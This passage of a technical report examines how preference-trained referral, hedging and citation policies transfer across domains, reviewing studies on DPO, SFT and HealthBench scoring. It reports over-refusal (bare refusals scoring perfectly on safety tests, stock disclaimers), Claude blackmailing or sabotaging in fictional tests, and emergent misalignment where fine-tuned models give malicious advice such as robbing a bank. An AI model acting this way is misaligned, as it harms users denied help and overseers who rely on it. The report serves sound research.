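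| Summaries (rating out of 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

After SFT, Mistral's score for choosing who should reply is 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the main text. DPO clearly improved this choice in both Mistral and Llama, but improved the judgement of urgency only in Llama. SFT was enough for recognising a urinary infection, a task that depended on two explicit criteria.

Savage and colleagues suggest that DPO gives models a deeper grasp of complex tasks because it includes negative examples. Their triage data can't support that explanation. With only two possible labels, rejecting "medical assistant" adds nothing to choosing "physician". If the model's reply is just a label, and the two labels share all the probability, the SFT loss can even be written as

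$$-\log p(y_w|x) = -\log \sigma\big(\log p(y_w|x) - \log p(y_l|x)\big)$$

This has the same form as the DPO loss with beta set to 1 and a reference model that assigns both labels equal probability. The gain must therefore come from how DPO weights the examples, or from the extra training and tuning that followed SFT. The study didn't include another round of SFT, which would have helped separate these explanations.

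The labels also came from a single physician, and the researchers removed ambiguous messages, where a referral policy is hardest to apply. The study is reasonable evidence that about 1,300 labelled messages can improve a small model's choice of whom to involve, but it doesn't show that the model would express that choice well in a reply to a patient.

### Measuring referrals

HealthBench, the test that Shi and colleagues used for medical quality, can measure more than whether a referral is present. OpenAI built it from 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria. Its themes include emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a judge model decides which ones an answer meets. The score for a conversation is

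$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

The ibuprofen question could be scored on four criteria, made up here as an example. An answer earns 8 points for telling the user not to take ibuprofen until they have checked, 5 for explaining the risk of bleeding, and 4 for naming a pharmacist or the prescribing doctor. It loses 6 for sending the user to an emergency department when nothing suggests a bleed.

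| Response | Points out of 17 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Specific referral | 17 | 100% |
| Specific referral plus a needless trip to the emergency department | 11 | 65% |
| Answer with a stock disclaimer | 5 | 29% |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0% |

A bare refusal scores zero on this test but gets the best possible score on the safety test that Shi and colleagues used. Running both tests can help a developer catch a model that scores well on safety only because it refuses to answer.

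*Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-32B improved on HealthBench from about 46% to 63.8%, then the best result for an open model. It scored 43.1% on a harder subset. Its teacher, gpt-oss-120b, scored 57.6% on the full test. These scores aren't comparable with those in Shi's table, because Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 with their own prompt.

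Zhou and colleagues' method also suggests how to write prompts for referral pairs. They generated 100,000 questions, varying who was asking (a patient, carer or doctor), the country, whether the area was urban or rural, and how much detail the question included. After learning from the teacher's answers, the model answered the questions, criticised its own answers for missing information, unsuitable language and safety risks, and rewrote them. They used the rewrites for SFT, but a developer could pair each rewrite with the first answer. Varying who is asking and where they live matters especially for referral, since telling someone four hours from a hospital to see a specialist tomorrow is poor advice.

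An overall score can still hide a bad referral policy, because it mixes referrals with accuracy and clear writing. The developer needs separate counts of missing referrals, needless referrals and bare refusals. Measuring a rate as low as ToolRLA's 1.5% requires a large test. On 200 routine questions, 1.5% is three answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%. Liu doesn't report how many questions the 1.5% is based on.

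### Protection or lost help

Researchers who favour disclaimers argue that users otherwise trust a model too much. Sharma and colleagues, quoted in Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, say that even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab has warned that people can trust health content too easily when it lacks disclaimers. A patient usually can't tell whether a fluent answer about ibuprofen is right or wrong, because it looks equally authoritative either way.

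The opposing argument is that a referral helps only people who can act on it. Someone without insurance, a nearby clinic or money for a lawyer may be asking the model because no expert is available. For that person, "consult a professional" is a refusal in practice. People who see a warning on every answer may also learn to skip it, even when it matters.

Much of this dispute concerns bare refusals and stock disclaimers, and a useful answer with a specific referral meets part of both arguments. But it doesn't settle the matter, because a useful answer may persuade some people that they no longer need to see anyone. A simple calculation shows when that matters. Suppose that the expected harm is 1 if the user sees an expert, 3 if they rely on the model's answer alone, and 6 if they act with no information. All the numbers are invented:

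| Access to an expert | Share who go after a refusal | Share who go after an answer with a referral | Harm after a refusal | Harm after an answer with a referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Difficult | 60% | 40% | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| None | 0% | 0% | 6.00 | 3.00 |

The refusal does less harm only when nearly everyone can see an expert and the answer leads many of them to skip the expert. If the answer leads nobody to do so, it is always better than the refusal, provided that relying on it is safer than acting with no information. That condition fails if the model is often wrong, and then the confidence thresholds for abstention should determine whether it answers. None of these studies measured how many people skip an expert because a model has helped them, although the choice between refusing and answering depends heavily on that number.

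A developer can reduce the conflict by putting the user's access to help into the prompts. Suppose the user asks about ibuprofen and adds that they can't get to a doctor or pharmacy until Monday. A rejected response might repeat "please see your doctor before taking any". The chosen response might read:

> I'd advise against taking ibuprofen before Monday, because with your blood thinner it could cause a bleed. A pharmacy or nurse advice line can suggest another painkiller over the phone today. Black stools or bleeding that won't stop would need emergency help straight away.

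## How well the trained conduct carries over to new domains

Suppose a hospital trains a model on preference pairs about medicines, and its legal office then uses the model for questions about leases. The model should cite the lease instead of a medicine leaflet and refer people to a lawyer instead of a pharmacist. It may well do so if the pairs taught it to refer people whenever a mistake could seriously harm them, but it won't if they taught it to mention a pharmacist whenever someone names a drug.

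Here the training pairs come from medicine, the source domain, and the developer tests the model in law, the target domain.

### Five kinds of shift

A shift is a difference between the training data and the test. The table gives five kinds, with what each could show about a rule learned in medicine:

| What changes | Example | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | A new question about aspirin and a blood thinner | The model hasn't just memorised the training answers |
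| The field | "My landlord says I have to leave by Friday. Do I?", with the lease pasted in | The rule doesn't depend on medical words |
| The prompt format or language | The same question in Spanish, or with a request for a one-line answer | The rule doesn't depend on how the training prompts looked |
| The length of the conversation | The user pasted in the lease twenty messages ago | The model still applies the rule when the source is far back |
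| The user's attitude | "I don't need a lawyer, just tell me" | The model keeps to the rule under pressure |

Moving from medicine to law usually changes several things at once. A lease is longer than a medicine leaflet, a lawyer may charge for advice that a pharmacist gives free, and the answer to a legal question depends on where the user lives. If the model fails, the developer can't tell which difference caused the failure. It helps to start with legal questions as similar as possible to the medical ones and then change one thing at a time.

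The pushback test needs two versions, one in which the user gives no reason to drop the referral ("Just tell me") and one in which the user does ("My lawyer has read the notice and says I can stay"). A model that repeats the referral in both cases has learned to repeat it whether or not the user gives a reason to drop it.

### Measuring what carries over

A model's score in the new field means little without its score there before training. Suppose that a model refers people on 30% of risky medical questions and 20% of risky legal ones. After training on medical pairs, the rates are 90% and 50%. The rate rose by 60 points in medicine and 30 in law, so half of the gain carried over:

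$$\text{share carried over} = \frac{\text{change in the target domain}}{\text{change in the source domain}} = \frac{50-20}{90-30} = 0.5$$

The developer also needs the same figures for routine legal questions. If needless referrals rose by 30 points too, the model has learned to refer people more often in law without learning which questions call for a referral.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

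Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, in one domain and tested them in another. They used three pairs of domains:

| Task | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
| Answering questions | A Reddit forum for engineering questions | A Reddit forum for cooking questions |
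| Responding safely to harmful requests | Cybercrime | Violence and physical harm |

The study did not test citation, hedging or referral. It is indirect evidence about a domain policy, and the safety task comes closest.

The study compared SFT and DPO with four other methods. KTO trains on single responses marked good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that use a reward model.

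For the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano compared each response with one written by a person, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won. These are the results for Llama's summaries when all the training data came from Reddit:

| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
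| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues judge the methods mainly by the gap between their performance in the source domain and in the target domain. They conclude that DPO and similar methods specialise too much in the source domain and fail to transfer, while GRPO avoids this problem.

The table supports the milder conclusion that almost all of the gain from SFT and DPO carried over to news. Together they raised the win rate by 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 on news, and the gap between the two domains was already 29 points before any training. GRPO and PPO did only slightly better than DPO on news. Their gaps are smaller because they did much worse than DPO on Reddit, where PPO left the model below its SFT score.

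The two win rates also have different baselines. On Reddit, the model's summaries are compared with those written by the people who wrote the posts, and on news with the outlet's own highlights, which may be harder to beat.

The OLMo results give more support to the worry about specialisation. Before training, the model's win rates on Reddit and news differed by only 2.6 points. After SFT on news summaries and DPO on Reddit pairs, its win rate rose 49 points to 91.0% on Reddit and 21 points to 60.4% on news. Less than half the gain carried over, even though the model had seen news summaries during SFT. How much of DPO's effect carries over to a new domain therefore depends on the model, so a developer can't assume that a figure measured on another model will apply to their own.

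### From engineers to cooks

On the question-answering task, nearly all the gaps were about 8 points or smaller. Karouzos and colleagues infer that much the same qualities make an answer helpful in both forums.

But a small gap can also mean that training had very little effect. The untrained Llama model won 61.4% of comparisons on cooking questions, and after SFT and DPO on engineering answers, it won 61.5%.

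The training did change how the model wrote. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The untrained model replied that they flavour the gravy. The model trained on engineering answers explained that they stop fat from running off the pan, smoking and catching fire. It also claimed to have had such a fire once, presumably imitating the style of forum posts.

To measure this change, the researchers instructed the judge to act as a culinary critic and mark down engineering jargon. The win rate of the model with engineering-only training fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. That drop is small, given that the judge's verdicts matched those of individual volunteers only 62 to 80% of the time and the new instructions were written to penalise this style. Still, the turkey answer shows how a general judge can miss a failure of transfer. A judge instructed to assess only whether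 a legal answer is helpful might accept "ask a professional soon" for a tenant who has to leave by Friday. The rubric should state whom a tenant can turn to and by when.

### Making pairs in the new field

The most effective remedy in the study was pseudo-labelling, which creates preference pairs in the target domain without human labels. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote a response to each target prompt. Its response became the chosen one, and the response already in the dataset became the rejected one.

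Better results could have come from the larger model's writing or from using the right field. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues also had the larger model write responses to the Reddit prompts:

| Training data | News win rate after SFT | News win rate after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 36.1% | 58.1% |
| Synthetic Reddit data | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| Synthetic news data | 83.4% | 78.5% |

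With DPO, better-written data raised the result by 4.8 points, and data from the right field raised it by another 15.6. Using a tenth of the synthetic news data barely lowered the result, to 77.1%, although a tenth was still nearly 29,000 examples.

DPO on the synthetic news pairs did worse on news than SFT on the chosen responses alone, which is another reason to compare against SFT before crediting the rejected responses with any improvement. The win rates may also overstate how well this method works. In a check of the pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's response to the original about 97% of the time, so the same judge will probably also prefer responses from a student that copies the larger model's style.

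The copying made the summaries less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means they all have the same meaning. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit pairs, and 0.07 with synthetic news pairs.

Summaries of different articles also became more alike. Those of articles on food fads, a Greek island and football technology all began with "The article discusses" and then covered what the author describes or recommends. About 10% of the summaries followed this pattern, close to the larger model's rate, compared with 0.2% of human-written ones. GPT-5-nano didn't penalise the pattern, because each summary reads well by itself.

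Some sameness is harmless in a domain policy. Two people who ask the same question about a notice to leave should get the same advice, but an identical referral in every legal answer would be no better than a stock disclaimer.

The sameness also suggests a confound. The larger model wrote every chosen response and none of the rejected ones, so its style identified the chosen response in every pair. A legal office can avoid this by using the model it is training to write both responses, one with the policy in the prompt and one without. A lawyer should then check a sample, including overuse pairs about routine questions.

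If the office has good past answers but no preference pairs, it can add the answers to SFT. In the summarising task, Llama's win rate on news was 57.3% with SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, compared with 36.1% with SFT on Reddit alone. It reached 65.6% with SFT on news, then SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit pairs, but only 56.8% without the SFT on Reddit. These experiments don't show that the same recipe would carry a referral rule over to legal questions.

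### Safe answers across kinds of harm

For the safety task, an OpenAI moderation model checked whether the responses were safe. These are OLMo's results:

| Training | Safe on cybercrime | Safe on violence and physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| DPO on human-labelled cybercrime pairs | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| KTO on the same data | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| SFT on synthetic responses about violence and physical harm | 99.8% | 95.6% |
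| The same SFT, then DPO on synthetic pairs | 74.5% | 63.1% |

About half of DPO's gain on cybercrime carried over to violence, compared with about three-quarters of KTO's. But even on cybercrime, nearly half of the DPO model's answers were still unsafe. The human labels recorded which of two responses was safer, so even a chosen response could be unsafe.

Results with the synthetic data suggest that refusal can transfer from violence to cybercrime, although Karouzos and colleagues take the low scores after SFT on cybercrime data as confirmation that it doesn't transfer between the two kinds of harm. The synthetic requests all concerned violence or physical harm, and every response declined the harmful part and offered a safe alternative. The trained model then answered safely on 99.8% of cybercrime requests. On Llama, too, DPO with this data produced safe answers on more than 99% of cybercrime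 requests. A rule seems to transfer much better when the chosen responses always follow it than when they just follow it more often than the rejected ones do.

This result is encouraging for referral, but the test used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The test can't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless questions about computers.

In the last row of the table, DPO undid much of what SFT had taught OLMo, although the chosen responses were safe. This didn't happen with Llama, or when the researchers used KTO or ORPO on OLMo. They suggest that DPO's contrast between responses can overwrite what SFT taught. If the chosen responses became less likely during training, a plot of their log-ratios would have shown the problem early.

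### Ranking responses to new prompts

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, left open how well it generalises to unfamiliar data. They said only that their first results suggested it generalised about as well as PPO.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) studied generalisation to new domains using the scores a DPO model implicitly gives to responses. They call each score the implicit reward, which is beta times the response's log-ratio. With beta at 0.1, the ibuprofen responses with log-ratios of +2 and −3 have implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, so the model ranks them correctly. The researchers compared this implicit reward model with an explicit one, a separate network that DPO does not use.

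One study compared the implicit reward model learned through direct preference optimisation with an explicit reward model. It trained each on one preference dataset and measured how often each ranked the preferred response first, both on unseen pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Across nine combinations of three language models and three training sets, the implicit model averaged 76.7% accuracy on unseen pairs from the training dataset, and the explicit model averaged 76.6%. On the other datasets, the averages were 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the experiments.

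DPO was about 3 points less accurate than an explicit reward model, but changing the dataset lowered the accuracy of both by 10 points or more. In the worst case, a small Gemma model trained with DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena correctly ranked only 52.4% of pairs in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people chose between two replies. The explicit reward model scored 54.2%, and guessing would give 50%. DPO trained on HH-RLHF's own pairs reached 70.8%, so the pairs weren't impossible to rank.

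Some of the loss in a new domain isn't a failure to generalise, because domain policies and the preferences of the people comparing answers may differ between settings. If a law firm wants every answer to end in a referral and a hospital doesn't, the choices of a model trained on the hospital's pairs should differ from the firm's labels.

Lin and colleagues also tested two shifts separately. For the prompt shift, they changed the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles labelled by the same people. For the response shift, they kept the prompts the same but used responses written by a different model. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests. A developer who moves to a new base model introduces a response shift even if the users and questions stay the same.

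The accuracy of the implicit reward matters because some developers use it to label new pairs. In iterative DPO, the model writes several responses to each new prompt, a reward ranks them, and the best and worst become the next pair. One Gemma model scored 10.1 on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised its score to 11.1 with the implicit reward and to 13.9 with an explicit reward model. The hospital's legal office would therefore do better to label its pairs with a judge and a legal rubric than with the log-ratios of the model trained on medicine.

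A model can rank responses correctly and still rarely write the better ones. Suppose that the reference model includes a referral in 0.1% of its answers about leases, and that training raises this to 1%. Because of this tenfold increase, the model may rank answers with a referral above those without one, but 99% of its own answers still leave the referral out. The experiments also used models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

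### Learning a format

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *METIS-SPECS*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that DPO generalises well. They compared DPO with SFT on a model that answers questions about images, training it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. To test generalisation, they renamed the tags and gave the new names in the prompt.

SFT learned the original format fastest but did worse than DPO with the renamed tags. DPO combined with an SFT term had the best overall balance.

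They measure that balance with a "generalization factor", which combines the gain on the familiar format with the gain on the new one and gives more weight to the new one. With the weight they use, it is

$$\Gamma = \frac{5\,G_{\text{familiar}}\,G_{\text{new}}}{4\,G_{\text{familiar}} + G_{\text{new}}}$$

A model that gained 40 points on the familiar format and 10 on the new one would score 11.8, while one that gained 20 on each would score 20 despite its smaller total gain. The measure therefore favours methods whose gains are a little smaller but transfer better, which may be the right choice for a domain policy that has to work in several departments.

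Lin's result is consistent with the other studies, because DPO can carry over better than SFT and still rank new responses less accurately than an explicit reward model. Lin compared DPO with a reward model, whereas Chen and colleagues compared it with SFT. Karouzos's figures for Llama agree with those of Chen and colleagues. Adding DPO to SFT on Reddit data raised the win rate on news from 36.1% to 58.1%.

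The shift was also mild. The task stayed the same and the prompt specified the new format, so the model only had to follow an instruction that resembled its training. A comparable test of a citation policy would train a model to cite the numbered sections of a leaflet, then tell it to cite the clauses of a lease. Success would show that training hadn't fixed the model on one citation style, but not that it would cite a lease without being asked.

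### Tests of citation, hedging and referral

The experiments on citing, hedging and referral mostly changed one or two things between training and testing. Trust-Align tested its models on new subjects in a familiar format, and Cheng tested a model on new questions of a familiar kind. Only the three-level study trained a form of referral in medicine and tested it in law, and it measured which prewritten response the model ranked first.

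On pressure, the nearest evidence is Blank and colleagues' finding on pushback. They tested factual answers, so nobody knows from their study whether a user can talk a model out of a trained referral. The table sets these results beside those on general skills:

| Study | Trained conduct | Test | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Citing documents, or declining if they lack the answer | Specialist questions | New questions and subjects | Citations mostly held up, but models declined too often |
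| Cheng and colleagues | Abstaining on trivia | Google searches | New questions | Refused 61% of unknown questions, against 70% on trivia |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Avoiding medical advice | Legal questions | New field | Ranked avoidance first on 74%, against 84% in medicine |
| Moon | Abstaining when unsure, through SFT | Request for a short reply | New format | Answered over 93% of questions, up from 1% |
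| Karouzos and colleagues | Summarising Reddit posts, Llama | News articles | New field | Win rate rose from 16% to 58% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Answering engineering questions, Llama | Cooking questions | New field | Win rate was 61% before and after |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Answering cybercrime requests safely, OLMo | Requests about violence and physical harm | New kind of harm | Safe answers rose from 48% to 58% |
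| Lin and colleagues | Ranking responses | Five other datasets | Several at once | 64% correct, against 77% on familiar data |
| Chen and colleagues | Using tags for reasoning and answer | Renamed tags | New format | Carried over better than with SFT |
| Blank and colleagues | General preferences | Pushback on correct answers | User pressure | Switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time, up from 12% |
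| None of these | Citation, hedging or referral | The same questions in another language | New language | Not tested |
| None of these | Citation, hedging or referral | A source or warning many messages back | Longer conversation | Not tested |
| None of these | Citation, hedging or referral | A user who rejects the caution or referral | User pressure | Not tested |

Other researchers may have run the tests in the last three rows. The hospital can also run them itself, starting with 100 risky and 100 routine questions about leases, before and after training. It can then repeat the risky ones in a second language, at the end of a long conversation, and with a user who says "just tell me". With 100 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is small enough to tell whether the model follows the rule in the new domain or only in medicine.

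## Why a trained rule spreads or stays narrow

A hospital's referral pairs about medicines can fit several rules at once. The model could learn to refer anyone who names a drug, anyone who uses medical words, or anyone who could come to serious harm through a mistake, or it could just become more cautious about everything. Other prompts can tell these rules apart:

| Prompt | Rule about drugs | Rule about medical words | Rule about risk | General caution |
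|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?" | Refer | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| "Who discovered penicillin?" | Refer | Refer | Answer | Refer |
| "What does 'cardiology' mean?" | Answer | Refer | Answer | Refer |
| "Can I rewire a socket myself?" | Answer | Answer | Refer | Refer |
| "How long should I boil an egg?" | Answer | Answer | Answer | Refer |

Each column is different, so the pattern of referrals shows which rule is closest to what the model learned. The model may have learned a mixture of rules, so finding out which referral rates have risen takes dozens of prompts of each kind, asked before and after training.

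Overuse pairs about medicines conflict with every rule in the table except the one about risk. But they also fit a narrower rule, "refer risky questions about drugs", which gives the right answer to every question about a medicine and the wrong answer to the question about the socket. Only pairs from another field can teach the model to distinguish the two rules.

Chance can also decide which rule a model learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small language models learned from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training data fitted both the grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order, but the two gave different answers on the test sentences. Even when 90% of the data was of a kind that encourages the grammatical rule, a few of the six-layer models used the shortcut and got every test sentence wrong, while most got every one right. These models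 differed only in their random seeds. Fine-tuned copies of one model may vary less because they start out identical. Still, a developer with the budget should train two or three copies with different seeds and test them all.

### Reasons as well as conduct

Anthropic ran into narrow learning while trying to correct its model Claude, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research in fictional tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several sets of training data by how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests:

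| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| A small set of advice conversations | About 1% |
| The advice conversations without the final rewrite | 19% |

The training data for the second row was about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the tests, yet training on them removed less than a third of the misconduct. For the next row, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be transparent and to oppose deception, sampled responses, and deleted the instructions before training. In their published examples, the assistant resists the temptation with or without the instructions, but it spends more of its answer explaining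 why when it has them.

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, so the conversations look quite unlike the tests. They total 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. A model drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The conversations barely helped without that rewrite.

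Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate reasons. The instructions and the rewrite could also have made the responses more thorough or changed what they advised, and no version removed only the reasons. The experiments mostly used SFT, on ethical dilemmas rather than citation or referral, and Anthropic was testing its own model. The results are still a strong reason not to judge a rule by a test that resembles the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

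*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of a smaller model, comes closer to varying only the reasons. The researchers had the same model revise answers to one set of harmful requests under four constitutions. One judged actions by their consequences, one by duties, one by virtues, and one told the assistant to defer to humans. They then trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers with SFT and asked it whether it agreed with various ethical statements. The copies leaned towards the theory behind their training answers, although the deferential one did so less clearly. This happened even when the harmful requests in training were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. Two models can therefore learn to refuse the same requests and still differ on questions that neither has seen.

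For a developer writing chosen responses, the sensible inference is to give the reason for a referral in terms that would also make sense in another field. In DPO the reason has to be part of the contrast too. In this made-up pair, the conduct is the same and only the reason differs. The chosen response is:

> It's safest not to take any until you've asked your pharmacist. The two together can cause bleeding, and your risk depends on your dose, which I can't check. A mistake could put you in hospital.

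The rejected one is:

> I wouldn't take any yet. The two together can cause bleeding, and I treat medicines with care. It's always best to speak to an expert, so I'd ask your pharmacist first.

Both responses have 33 words, so length can't distinguish the better one. A possible serious mistake and a missing fact are equally good reasons to refer a tenant to a lawyer, whereas "medicines are a subject that I treat with care" applies only to medicines. But because both responses contain a referral, such pairs carry the risk that Razin and colleagues found with pairs of refusals, so they should be a minority of the dataset.

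### Training a whole character with DPO

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used DPO to give three small open models a character, such as a humorous, caring or candid one. A written constitution of about ten first-person statements described each character. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen responses with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones without it. Some prompts were general, and others targeted a particular statement. Beta was 0.1, and the loss included a small SFT term.

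After DPO, each model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues then used these texts for SFT. The idea was that a model describing its character would fill in details that the constitution leaves out.

Researchers tested whether the character would survive a change of prompt by adding instructions such as to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. A separate classifier then predicted from each answer which of 11 characters the model had. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Trained characters persisted better on average, and best after both stages of training.

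A harder test began each conversation with an answer from the untrained model. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to reply after a first answer that was out of character. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

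A referral policy also has to hold up after an earlier answer in the conversation has left out a needed referral. After DPO alone, one missed referral may well make another more likely. The second stage clearly helped, but it also added training, and Maiya and colleagues didn't compare it with an equal amount of other SFT.

These tests measure manner rather than judgement, so a model that mentioned a pharmacist in every answer would be easy to classify. Because GLM wrote all the chosen responses, the classifier may also have partly recognised GLM's style. Training a model in a character also doesn't guarantee that it will behave as the character is described. The "flourishing" character is a candid assistant that tells hard truths, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.9% after training in that character.

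### How bad advice spreads

The most dramatic cases of a narrow lesson spreading involve bad conduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time, using 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Every set of wrong answers led to some malicious or unethical answers, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

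In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow fault leads to harmful conduct in unrelated areas. Turner and colleagues (2025) showed this in smaller open models, including some trained on bad medical advice. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, a model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts from outside medicine, finance and sport to test models trained on bad advice in one of those fields. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

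The usual explanation is that the text a model learns from before it is trained as an assistant contains many kinds of character, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Fine-tuning that rewards wrong answers about cars can make those answers more likely by strengthening a character who would give them. That character would also behave badly on other subjects, so the model gives malicious answers about money too.

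Wang and colleagues looked for these characters using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and brought it close to normal in misaligned ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the relevant pattern can be found before any harmful training, so it is less likely to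 be a by-product of that training.

The spread is uneven, however. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that prompts further from the training data in the original model's internal representation were less likely to draw misaligned answers after training, in all twelve settings tested. The two accounts are compatible, since training could strengthen a character most on prompts that resemble the training data. For the hospital, the distance account suggests a quick check before training of how close questions about leases lie to the medical prompts. None of these studies has shown that the same distance predicts the spread of a referral policy.

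None of this work used DPO. In a preference pair, bad advice normally sits in the rejected response, where training makes it less likely. The danger is an unnoticed error in the chosen response. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once a quarter of the SFT data was subtly wrong health advice. This is another reason to have a clinician check the chosen responses.

### Whether careful conduct spreads as well

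For three reasons, the experiments on bad advice don't show that training a model on careful medical advice would make it careful about leases, even if training it on bad medical advice makes it malicious about money.

GPT-4o showed no misalignment on Wang's questions before or after training on correct advice. Its misalignment score was already zero and couldn't improve, so the control doesn't show whether good conduct spread.

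Spread is also easier to detect for bad conduct than for careful conduct. Any malicious answer counts, whether it concerns bank robbery or world domination. Careful conduct requires the model to refer a tenant who must leave by Friday to an expert, but not a tenant who asks what "tenant" means. A general shift in character can make both referrals more likely, although only the first is correct.

A model can return to an old character more easily than it can acquire a new judgement. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it briefly on correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Good conduct spread from health to other subjects, but the model was regaining behaviour it had recently had, whereas a model that has never judged when a lease needs a lawyer would have to learn to do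 so.

The best direct evidence that good conduct can spread comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual training data with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, open uncertainty and care about serious risks. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. The tests covered deception, cheating on coding tasks and similar failures.

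A second experiment used conversations from many fields. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept those conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, the model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. Including medical and legal questions in the data is therefore not enough. The training signal also has to favour the behaviour the developer wants, which in DPO means the chosen response must show more of it than the rejected one.

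Rewarding the traits in many fields also made the model more cautious in everyday conversations, where refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't explain the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when questions that either model refused were excluded. But even a small rise matters for a domain policy, since most questions that reach a deployed model are routine. At those rates, a hospital's model that receives 10,000 routine questions a day would refuse another 120.

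### Choosing among the remedies

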